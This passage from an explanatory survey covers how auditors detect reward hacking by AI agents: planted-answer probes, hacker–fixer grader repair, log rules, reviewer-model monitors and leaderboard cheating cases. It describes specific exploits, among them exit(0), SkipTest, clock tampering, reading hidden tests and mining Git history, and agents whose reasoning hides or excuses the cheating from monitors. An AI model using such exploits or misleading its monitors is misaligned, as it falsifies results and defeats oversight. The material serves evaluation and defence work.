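An auditor can test whether an agent used a loophole, not just whether it needed it, by leaving the loophole in place and changing what it contains. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did this with models they had trained to copy the answers to maths problems. The prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. To label a response as gamed, the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. They consider this stricter than deleting the answer. A model that can solve the problem may still pass after a deletion, but it will fail if it copies a wrong answer.

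An auditor could do the same with a repository by planting a plausible but broken fix in its later history. A submission that reproduces the planted mistake is strong evidence of copying, especially if nobody would make that mistake by accident. But an agent that tests the planted fix and finds the error may then solve the task honestly, so this probe also misses some cases where an agent used the loophole.

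*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) takes a related approach by adding loopholes to existing environments and making each loophole's use detectable by a program. This measures an agent's willingness to game a task, but it cannot correct an existing benchmark score, because the original benchmark did not contain those loopholes.

### Repairing the grader with hacker–fixer loops

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ImpossibleBench, automates the repair of graders. The researchers first asked three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the intended work. The models could not see the graders but found exploits for 323 tasks (16%). Many tasks had several independent loopholes, so repairing one was often not enough.

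The researchers' hacker–fixer loop uses three language-model agents:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the task without doing the work.
2. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the grader to reject that exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the grader's code, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary agent. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to the code the tasks have in common.

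Access to the grader's code helped the hacker find an unusual exploit on KernelBench. The benchmark calculates a kernel's speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the kernel's. One submission found the reference program in memory and made it do unnecessary work before each measurement, producing a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attacks by an agent without access to the code used this trick. A simpler exploit replaced Python's timer with a function that always returned zero. The repaired grader runs the two programs in separate processes, protects the timer and generates inputs from unpredictable seeds.

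To test the repairs, Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 15 publicly reported exploits and collected 133 attacks on a matrix multiplication task. They tested only this task because all 100 tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same grader. An attack succeeded if the grader reported a speed-up of at least 12 times. Of these attacks, 62% succeeded against the original grader and none succeeded after eight rounds of repairs. The success rates of attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 devised without hints fell from 76% and 61% to zero, even though the hacker and the fixer both used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash.

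However, the researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the grader. This makes the scores directly comparable, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to the repairs. The hacker in the loop was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended. A grader that blocks known attacks may well have other loopholes. BenchJack, for example, found new exploits after each benchmark's first repairs.

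The final KernelBench grader also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so the loop didn't detect that the repairs blocked it. After a language model relaxed the two repairs responsible, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and the attacks still failed.

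Results were weaker on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the graders differ more. The success rate of attacks based on known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, while that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though the loop included a real solver. In one statistical-model debugging task, the repaired grader rejected valid solutions that changed the model's objective. An auditor who regraded old runs with the repaired graders could mistake such rejections for evidence of gaming. Before blaming an agent for a lower score, the auditor should run a varied set of known honest solutions through the repaired grader.

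Some graders can't be fixed. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, ordinary deletion leaves the same result, so checking the final state can't show whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### Varying form and content separately

Changing the environment is less useful when the grader is a language model that scores written work, because the loophole may be the grader's preference for a certain style. Evaluator Stress Tests look for this preference by making two altered versions of the submission. One changes the form, such as the headings, length or tone, but keeps the meaning. The other keeps the form but damages the content, for example by reversing a conclusion.

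A report might score 9 out of 10 as written, 6 with plain formatting, and 8.5 with its original formatting but a false central calculation. The grader's score evidently depends more on the formatting than on the calculation.

This result shows that the grader is flawed, but not that the agent exploited the flaw, because an honest writer may also use headings. The evidence of exploitation is stronger if an agent's scores rose during training and the gain disappears once every report has the same format. Someone also has to confirm that reformatting the reports did not change their meaning, since removing a table may remove information.

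### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues developed another probe, TRACE, which leaves the task unchanged and interrupts the model's reasoning. They assume that taking a shortcut requires less work than solving the problem. They cut off the chain of thought at various points, force the model to answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. They then plot the reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use. The TRACE score is the area under that curve, which is different from the AUC used to measure a detector.

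For example, suppose the researchers cut the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that copies a hidden answer might earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.93. A model that has to work out the answer might earn 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, for an area of about 0.33. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the model's average before training.

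The researchers tested TRACE on small Qwen models they had trained on tasks with planted loopholes. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. In one maths experiment, TRACE scored close to 1, while a much larger model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. The corresponding scores on code were about 0.6 and below 0.1. These loopholes were simple, and TRACE is unlikely to work on questions that a model can answer without reasoning or by guessing from a list of options.

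TRACE needs the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model answer from part of it. Most outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models. They can run TRACE on an open-weight model, though they may not have the earlier version needed to set the threshold. The token counts that developers publish can't replace the chain of thought, because in these experiments the length of the reasoning did not show when the models began to game their tasks.

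### When the agent notices

A probe can change an agent's behaviour by making the environment look like a test. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

Missing history can have a similar effect. In Rajendhran's rerun, two agents noticed that the history had been cut off and tried to download more. If an agent loses one loophole and finds another, its score may not fall, and the auditor will underestimate how much it depends on gaming. An agent may also behave better than usual if it suspects it is being tested. Sonnet 5.5, for example, gamed fewer of Ghosh's tasks after it was notified that the session was being recorded.

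Keeping the older commits makes a probe less conspicuous than leaving a single commit. The auditor can also compare logs from the changed runs with logs from the placebo runs. If agents mention tests or search for missing files much more often in the changed runs, the change has affected more than the loophole.

In a well-sealed environment, attempts at gaming fail, so the score doesn't reveal them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large projects, without internet access or the projects' later Git history. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the available history, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. Some kept looking after recognising that they were in a benchmark.

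Gui does not count routine commands such as `git log --all` as gaming, even if they reveal later commits. But the most serious category includes listing installed packages, and one of the 20 tasks was to fix a package's dependencies on Arch Linux. An agent working honestly on that task would have good reason to inspect the package database, so we can't tell from the command alone whether it was looking for the answer.

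## Searching action logs for signs of gaming

An action log can show how an agent reached a correct answer, which the submitted files often cannot. But the volume of material makes logs hard to review. When AISI reviewed 6,390 logs from its cybersecurity tests, most contained between 100 and 800 messages. An auditor with that much material usually starts with fixed rules, which take very little computation, then has a language model read individual runs, and finally compares runs with one another.

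### Counts and fixed rules

Simple counts can reveal strange runs before anyone reads a log. One of the nine models in AISI's review called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The model was typing refusals into the tool, although the count alone looks like mass guessing. AISI also looked for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

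Fixed rules search for particular actions. These four are common starting points:

| Rule | Gaming it can catch | Honest work that triggers it | A route it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads of grader, solution or hidden test files | Copying the expected answers | Listing directories to see what is there | A script that opens every file on the disk |
| Edits outside the task's scope | Altered tests or libraries | Installing packages; updating tests after renaming a function | Code in the right file that alters a library when it runs |
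| Searches for the benchmark's name | Looking for published solutions | Reading the documentation of a dataset with the same name | Searching for a sentence from the bug report |
| Changes to clocks or exit behaviour | Fake running times; tests that stop early | Writing a timer or a command-line program | Slowing down the reference program |

The rules should search the agent's commands separately from their output. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) points out that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, revealed folder names such as "/benchmark/". A search of the full log for "benchmark" would flag every run that hit such an error, regardless of what the agent had done.

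*FrogNano* (2026), a paper about a small coding model, reports how well such rules worked on 2,499 bug-fixing runs. The rules flagged 546 runs. A language model then reviewed each flagged run, using the original fix and the suspicious commands, and confirmed gaming in 31 (5.7%). The false alarms came largely from ordinary debugging with Git, downloads of data linked in the bug report, and legitimate new tests. Although the rules were deliberately broad, they excluded 78% of the runs from review. But the language model judged only flagged runs, so the number of gamed runs the rules missed is unknown. The paper also reports gaming attempts in 3.07% of runs, which does not match 31 out of 2,499 (1.2%).

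The rules in *FrogNano* separate matches that can only send a run to review from those that can support a verdict. Running `git log` gets a run reviewed, but it counts as gaming only if the agent obtained hidden material, such as the fix itself. The researchers also record separately whether gaming was present and whether it could have changed the score. If an agent deletes a check from a test file that the harness later overwrites, the gaming is present but ineffective, whereas the same deletion in an unprotected test file might turn a failure into a pass. None of the gaming attempts they found succeeded.

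A search rule finds only the behaviour its writer anticipated. Dubois and colleagues, whose guide brings together practices from AISI, CAISI, METR and others, show this with refusals, which are simpler than gaming. They searched logs for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that used other words. An agent can game a task in far more ways than it can word a refusal. A rule that looks for `cat /tests` will miss a Python script that opens the same file, and the auditor will see fewer flags and may conclude that gaming has declined. The auditor can guard against this only by reading some unflagged runs. Random ones are useful, and so are successes that took suspiciously few steps, which the guide also recommends reading.

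### Having a language model read each run

A reviewer model can search a log without being given the exact command in advance, and it can follow what happened after a suspicious step, which often settles whether the step mattered. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a review prompt from Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, with additions by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The prompt lists places to look, such as the file that stores the reward, and has the reviewer judge a lookup by what it gave the agent, regardless of which site it used. An agent passes if it consults documentation and then writes its own solution, and a request that returned an error does not count as getting an answer. A run that earned no reward also passes, even if the agent tried to cheat, so the verdicts don't measure how often agents try to cheat.

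Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared reviewer models with people in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Among other things, they tested whether the reviewers could spot runs in which the agent had access to the answer. The estimates below come from 333 runs that people labelled, out of 1,081.

| Reviewer | Runs with a leaked answer that it flagged | Other runs that it flagged |
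|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
| Either model | 75% | 20% |
| Both models' scores averaged and rounded down | 39% | 4% |

These figures only approximate detection rates for gaming. For example, a run counted as having a leaked answer if the bug report spelled out the fix, though reading the bug report isn't gaming. The human graders could also see the reviewers' output, which may have made their labels more likely to agree with it.

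The errors were concentrated in particular benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, where agents have to break into vulnerable software, the reviewers flagged almost every run, probably because hunting for hidden information is the task. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent was supposed to run three programs and read two labels off the resulting plot. It found the labels in the plotting code instead and never ran the programs. A reviewer caught this, which required understanding the task. A list of forbidden files would not have been enough, because the agent was allowed to open the plotting code.

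Reviewer models also make mistakes that rules do not. Dubois and colleagues warn that these models sometimes start doing the task in the log instead of grading it, or report content that is not there. Requiring message numbers for every accusation makes invented content easy to catch. Long logs may have to go to the reviewer in pieces, which can separate a lookup from its use. An unlisted route is less of a problem for a reviewer model than for a rule, but only if the route looks odd within a single run.

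### CAISI's review of its own evaluations

Hamin and Edelman used reviewer models to search CAISI's past logs for cheating. This search produced the SWE-bench Verified rates given earlier. The tool, described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), gave each reviewer the log, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list had examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. Three models reviewed each run and rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. The tool reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

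People then checked every successful case before CAISI published it:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found the secret answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Removed checks or added special cases to satisfy the tests | o4-mini: 5 |
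| Internal version of CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Several models, including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o (no count for each) |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted that. Several models gamed the same few CVE-Bench tasks, so the loopholes in those tasks did not depend on one model's behavior.

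Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All the models tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, the tool found eight instances of o4-mini editing the tests, which the grader restored before scoring. Opus 4 looked at later commits in some repositories, but not at the fix it needed. The statement about human checking covers only the successful cases, so the counts of failed attempts are less certain. CAISI also cautions that its tool may have missed cases and that some models had more runs than others, so the table doesn't rank models reliably. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

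CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises auditors to start with reviewer models that flag too much. An early version might flag every internet search, or every success that differs from the expected solution. People then read the flags, tighten the criteria, and save their labels for testing later versions. Auditors can also look for unclear criteria in cases where the reviewer models disagree.

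Context made a large difference. The reviewers struggled to work out from the log whether an agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the result. They also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for gaming until CAISI supplied the official write-ups. However, a reviewer given one solution may distrust an honest agent that found another.

Some false positives came from CAISI's own instructions. Its old CVE-Bench prompt prohibited looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to download the source code. The new prompt allows that but prohibits looking up exploits or detailed analyses. Clearer rules like this also reduced false positives. CAISI recommends publishing logs as well. By reading other people's logs, it discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.

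### Looking across runs

Some gaming looks suspicious only when you compare runs. Suppose an agent opens a file called `notes.md` and then repairs `median` correctly. A reviewer who sees only that run has no reason to object. But if the agent opens a file of that name in 90 unrelated repositories and always finishes within three commands, the reviewer should check what the files contain.

Deshpande and colleagues had a detector list the outliers in each group of runs and describe any gaming in its own words. A second model then matched the descriptions to known categories. Their best detector did much better when it could compare several runs. Because the detector did not need a list of tricks, it could in principle report a new one. But their runs averaged only 26.5 messages. AISI's cybersecurity logs have hundreds of messages each, so a group of them would be far too long to compare in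 the same way.

Meerkat, a tool presented in 2026, is designed to search large numbers of runs. It groups similar runs, then a language-model agent searches the groups for behaviour that the auditor has described in ordinary words and looks more closely at anything promising. A per-run monitor, by contrast, reads each log on its own. Meerkat's developers report that it found nearly four times as many cases of gaming on Cybench as previous audits had. This suggests that the earlier methods missed many cases, but the comparison can't show how many cases Meerkat missed as well.

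Comparing runs produces its own false alarms. Hundreds of runs may share a striking pattern because the harness makes every agent read the same instruction file, or because the model has a harmless habit, such as deleting its own test scripts. Comparison can also miss an exploit that works on only one task, since it creates no such pattern. If nearly every run uses the same loophole, a search for outliers can flag the few honest runs instead, so the auditor also needs runs by other agents on the same tasks.

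### The Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard

Meerkat's developers used it on submissions to the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard. In 415 of its 429 runs (97%), the top submission, QuantFlow's agent Pilot, read a directory of tests that should have been inaccessible.

The agent that read the tests may have hard-coded the answers, or it may have written a proper solution after seeing exactly what the grader would check. Either way, it had an unfair advantage, particularly on the tasks whose tests did not match the instructions, because it knew requirements that other agents had to guess.

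One such read would be weak evidence, because an agent exploring an unfamiliar machine might open the directory by chance. If this happened in one honest run out of 20, which is a generous guess, we would expect it in about 21 of 429 runs, and 415 would be virtually impossible. The repetition therefore rules out accidental discovery and suggests a cause shared by nearly all the runs.

All the runs used the same harness, so a single setup mistake could account for all 415 cases, and we can't conclude that the model decided to cheat 415 times. According to Terminal-Bench, QuantFlow had uploaded each task's `tests/` folder as part of the agent's setup. QuantFlow said it did this by accident while adapting its internal testing code for the official submission. Either way, the harness put the files there, and we can't tell from the agent's commands whether QuantFlow uploaded them deliberately.

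Terminal-Bench removed Pilot and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. It also removed OB-1 from its leaderboard, because OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program. OpenBlock later apologised publicly. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero but did not report removing the agent.

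The penalties differ because Terminal-Bench's new rules distinguish "reward hacking" from "cheating". Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole, and the run scores zero. Cheating is when the submitter alters the benchmark to help their agent or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and Terminal-Bench takes down the whole submission. Submitters must now provide logs for every run that passed. A language-model judge reads all the logs, and submitters can challenge its findings.

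Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* describes the submission process for the next version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Automatic checks reject submissions with altered time limits, missing logs of passing runs or fewer than five attempts per task. A language model then analyses the logs, and the leaderboard's administrators make the final decision. The submitted runs become public, and the submitter generally cannot edit or delete them afterwards.

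Harbor has also published *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 runs for testing judges. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, caught 466 of the 467 runs in which the harness had leaked information, with no false alarms. That is encouraging for a known kind of leak, but most of the runs came from one team and only 154 of the 1,000 were clean. On gaming by the model itself, the judge wrongly flagged two of 158 runs, a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Where only 0.2% of runs are gamed, that rate would produce more than six false alarms for every real case.

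### The model, the harness or the benchmark

An auditor can't tell who leaked an answer just from finding it in a log, but can narrow down the possibilities by checking where the answer came from and who else could access it.

| Finding | Most likely source of the fault |
|---|---|
| Agents from several developers find the same file | The benchmark |
| The file is there before the model's first action, but only in one developer's runs | The harness |
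| The harness's instructions tell the model to fetch or read it | The harness |
| The model searches for it without any such instruction | The model, using a loophole in the environment |

The best way to check whether the model or the harness is to blame is to run the same model in a clean harness. If Pilot's model never looked for tests there, it would be unfair to call the model a cheat because of what it read in Pilot, but if it did look for them, the model and Pilot would share the blame. ForgeCode is a harder case because the harness makes the agent prepare notes, and the agent fetched the solution while doing so. An auditor would need the exact instructions to know whether anyone had told the agent to search the web.

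A leaked test makes the score unreliable regardless of the source of the leak, but the source matters a great deal when deciding what to publish about the model. Harbor treats a harness leak as the root cause. When a run has one, a judge only has to identify the leak, and its verdict on the model's own gaming does not count.

### What to ask a developer to keep

Pilot's reads were visible because the logs recorded them. OpenBlock's encrypted solutions were inside the agent's own program, where a log of shell commands might never have shown them. An auditor should therefore ask for more than the commands, preferably before the runs take place:

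| Record | What the auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Every command and tool call, with times, full arguments and full output, including those of sub-agents | What the agent read and ran |
| All prompts, the harness's code and version, and every file it added | Whether the harness supplied the answer |
| A copy of the files at the start and end of each run | Whether leaked material was already there, and which edits remained |
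| Network requests and what they returned | Whether a lookup found the solution |
| The grader's code and its result for each test | Whether an attempt could have changed the score |
| Every run, including failed, interrupted and repeated ones | How often the agent tried, and whether the developer chose the best runs |

The developer should store these records where the agent cannot edit them. Network records are most useful if a separate system makes them, because a program that the agent starts can send data without the harness detecting it. AISI learned of one incident when its security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through the anonymity network Tor. The developer should also take particular care to log sub-agents' work, because *Transect* (2026), a package for analysing long runs, can reconstruct that work only as far as the original log recorded it.

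The grader's records matter as much as the agent's. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which a language model received the task, the agent's log and the outcome, but no record of events outside the agent's view or of how the reward was produced. It missed 65% of the gamed runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is worse than chance. The sample was small and came from only 26 tasks. Still, the contrast with the near-perfect results on Harbor's dataset illustrates that a reviewer can do well only when the log contains the decisive evidence.

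Terminal-Bench requires logs for passing runs, which is enough to check a score but not to measure how often an agent tries to game its tasks, because failed attempts may be in runs whose logs were never submitted. Missing logs for passing runs are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent passed 400 tasks, the developer supplies complete logs for 300 of them, and the auditor finds 15 gamed runs. Even if the auditor missed nothing in those logs, the share of passing runs that were gamed could be from 3.75%, if none of the other 100 were gamed, to 28.75%, if all of them were. Assuming that the missing runs resemble the others would give 5%, but that is reasonable only if the logs went missing for a reason unrelated to what the agent did.

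## How much detection is lost when the reasoning is hidden

An action-only monitor may miss gaming that the agent's reasoning would have revealed. Researchers have measured this loss by testing monitors with and without the agent's text. Their estimates range from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points of recall, because they hid different text, used different monitors and looked for different kinds of gaming.

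### Evidence that was already in the actions

The best-known comparison comes from Baker and colleagues in 2025. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model on coding tasks, two monitors based on GPT-4o checked the runs. One read everything, including the chain of thought, while the other saw only the tool calls and final outputs. The agent had found two exploits that worked in nearly every training environment. Its code either called `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run, or raised a `SkipTest` exception, which made the testing software skip the tests.

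| Monitor | Recall on `exit(0)` | Recall on `SkipTest` | Recall on both | Share of flags that involved either exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The researchers identified gamed runs by searching the agent's output for the text of the two exploits. The evidence was therefore always in the actions, but the action-only monitor missed it in 40% of those runs. The reasoning helped because in it the agent explained in plain language what the code was for. GPT-4o is weak by current standards, and a better monitor might have closed much of the gap without the reasoning. For exploits that an auditor already knows, a text search would have been better than either monitor. Finding unfamiliar exploits is harder, and these recall figures don't measure how much the reasoning helps with that.

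The monitor that read the reasoning also flagged more runs that had neither of the two exploits. The figures in the table imply that it flagged about 28 such runs for every 100 runs with one of the exploits, compared with about 14 for the action-only monitor. Some of those runs contained other kinds of gaming, so they were not all false alarms. The researchers did not compare the monitors at the same false-positive rate, and a lower threshold might have let the action-only monitor catch some of the exploits it missed.

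METR compared monitors at a fixed false-positive rate and found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to how well they detected gaming. MALT, its labelled dataset, built partly from anomalous scores and keyword searches, includes 103 examples of gaming by agents that nobody had told to game. METR's best monitor, GPT-5, caught 87% of gamed runs at a false-positive rate of 5%, roughly the share of runs that METR's staff have time to review. Hiding the reasoning did make sandbagging harder to detect. METR suspects that sandbagging differs from gaming in this way because an agent has to do something to game a task, such as writing code, whereas sandbagging may leave no trace in the output.

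This comparison is based on few runs. METR's published counts add up to 98 gamed runs, five of them with two labels. Only 45 had visible reasoning, so a loss of five percentage points would be about two runs. In 24 of the 45, the only gaming label was for ignoring the task's instructions. For example, one agent wrote its own training examples for a model although the task prohibited training on hand-written responses. A monitor can often detect this kind of gaming by comparing the code with the instructions.

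The 87% may also be too high because the honest and gamed runs came from different mixes of models. Of the 1,014 honest runs that METR reviewed by hand, 988 came from two Claude models, while OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 gamed runs. If GPT-5 is more likely to flag runs in o3's style than in Claude's, whether or not they are gamed, it will seem better at detecting gaming than it is.

METR also tested the monitors on summaries at most half as long as the original reasoning, and they did about as well as with the full text. This matters to auditors who receive only a summary from the developer. But a monitor that hardly needs the reasoning won't perform much worse if a summary leaves something out. In addition, METR told the summarising model to keep all the key information, and a developer may have other priorities.

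METR's monitors sometimes missed specification gaming even when the evidence was in plain view. One agent that was asked to speed up a kernel instead replaced the clock with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed, and explained the change in a code comment. A monitor based on o4-mini had all the access it needed to catch this, as with `exit(0)`, but it gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

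### Agents that were told to game

The largest dataset, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), suggests a bigger loss. It contains 3,632 gamed runs and 2,352 honest ones by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 331 command-line tasks. To get so many gamed runs, the researchers prompted the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. They then made two altered versions of each gamed run and had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each version was, from 0 to 1.

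| Version of the gamed runs | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives | Average suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the prompt to game and the agent's text | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Prompt removed and text rewritten to avoid mentioning hacking | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Prompt removed and text blanked | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

Recall fell much more than AUC. Honest runs had an average suspicion score of only 0.18, so the blanked runs still usually scored higher than honest ones. But more than half of the blanked runs scored below the threshold that kept the false positive rate to 5%.

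The drop from 82% to 44% reflects more than the hidden reasoning, because the original runs also contained the prompt to game, which no real log would include. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tested a simple classifier that used only which words appeared in the first two steps of a run. Its AUC was about 0.97, the same as GPT-5.4's when it read the whole run. The 82% may therefore largely reflect how easy the prompt is to spot.

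The drop from 82% to 62% reflects both removing the prompt and rewriting the text, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The rewriting was also incomplete. An automated check by Belenky and colleagues flagged 34% of the rewritten runs because the agent still seemed to reveal that it had been assigned to game the task. They designed the check to err toward flagging, so the true share may be lower.

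The drop from 62% to 44% is therefore the best remaining estimate of how much the agent's text helped detection, but it is less precise than thousands of runs would suggest. Belenky and colleagues discarded the flagged runs and repeated the rewritten-text test on 442 of the remaining ones, with the same judge and prompt. Recall was 71% instead of 62%, although removing the leftover mentions should, if anything, have made detection harder. The repeat included only 219 honest runs, so the 5% threshold depended on about 11 of them. The researchers also lacked the original software for running the judge, which may have affected the result.

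Another problem is that Bercovich and colleagues altered only the gamed runs. The honest runs kept their text, and the monitor's average suspicion of them is identical in all three comparisons. In a real audit, the reasoning behind honest runs would be hidden too. The true loss would be larger than 18 points if honest agents' explanations usually reassure the monitor, because hiding them would cause more false alarms. It would be smaller if many of the false alarms come from odd remarks by honest agents.

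All three agents were commercial models whose raw reasoning is unavailable to ordinary customers, so the blanked text was presumably what the agents wrote between commands, not the reasoning that developers hide. Many auditors with an action log can read those messages. None of the three versions kept the messages and removed only the reasoning, which would have most closely matched an outside auditor's position.

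### What the actions reveal

GPT-5.4 had no special training for reading runs without text. Belenky and colleagues tested whether a detector trained only on actions could make up for the missing text. They used a small encoder model that turns each run into a list of 128 numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. The gamed runs were the rewritten ones that had passed their check.

| Encoder trained on | Tested on | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives |
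|---|---|---|---|
| Text and actions | Text and actions | 0.95 | 83% |
| Text and actions | Actions | 0.62 | 9% |
| Actions | Actions | 0.76 | 23% |

The middle row makes the text look more valuable than it is, because that encoder had learned to rely on it. The version trained on actions alone did better, but still missed more than three quarters of the gamed runs. Belenky and colleagues conclude that actions are a real but weak signal of gaming.

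This is too pessimistic as a general conclusion. The encoder has only 14 million parameters and the researchers trained it on a laptop, whereas GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 0.92 on the blanked runs. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the encoder also had to separate gamed runs from runs in which an agent was told to game but did not pass by gaming, and GPT-5.4 was given the honest runs with their text. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the encoder missed much of the evidence in the actions.

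The action-trained encoder was best at recognising agents that searched for the grader. Telltale commands included searching for files with "check" or "verify" in their names, printing a file of sanity checks, and extracting the text from a program to search it for "secret". The gamed runs it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents also use often.

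How much detection is lost also depends on the kind of gaming. An agent that replaces a system program has to run an unusual command, but an agent that submits a method far too simple for the task may do nothing unusual. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the agents' text, detection fell most for overly simple methods and for solutions that followed the wording of the task but not its intent. With the text blanked, the AUC also varied by agent, from 0.95 for GPT-5.4's gamed runs to 0.93 for Opus 4.6's and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

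Long, complicated tasks make gaming harder to detect even when the monitor can read the agent's text. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review runs that passed the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench. On the short LiveCodeBench problems, the monitors caught 86–89% of these runs. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers did not repeat the test without the agents' text, but the results show that access to it doesn't guarantee high recall.

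### Text that misleads the monitor

An agent's text can also make gaming harder to detect. In the Django task described earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 justified its preference for the old setting name as "backward compatibility". The monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted this explanation because it sounded plausible and the code supported both names. It missed that preferring the old name contradicted the task. A monitor that saw only the task, the test and the code might have been less likely to make this mistake.

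Belenky and colleagues measured a similar effect on their text-reading encoder. They took 30 gamed runs that the encoder had caught and had another model rewrite the agent's text in neutral technical language, without changing the commands. The encoder still caught 23, but the average probability of gaming that it assigned fell from 0.89 to 0.62.

Text can also make a run look worse than it was. Some agents in Terminal Wrench were told to game the task but either solved it legitimately or earned nothing. GPT-5.4 gave these runs a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. Belenky and colleagues regard the high scores as correct, because the agents had discussed how to cheat. Some of the agents had presumably tried to cheat and failed. But an auditor who wants to know which scores to correct would have to treat these flags as false alarms.

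Running a monitor twice, once with the text and once without, would have caught very little extra gaming in the existing data. Baker and colleagues' action-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other monitor missed. Of 167 gamed runs, Belenky and colleagues' text-reading encoder caught 143. Their action-trained encoder caught only seven more and added 43 false alarms. A second pass would make more sense for runs in which the agent defends an odd choice at length, as in the Django example.

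### Gaming that the agent does not mention

Reasoning can reveal gaming only if the agent writes about it, and in the experiments AISI published in July 2026, agents often did not. AISI's monitor read runs from its cybersecurity tests, including the reasoning where available, and labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. It found that all five models attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives figures from AISI's charts. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason. GPT-5.6 Sol did produce reasoning, but in 40% of cases that reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action.

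These percentages cover only cheating that the monitor caught, so they exclude cheating that was obvious from neither the actions nor the reasoning. When an action came with no reasoning, the monitor caught the cheating from the action and its context alone.

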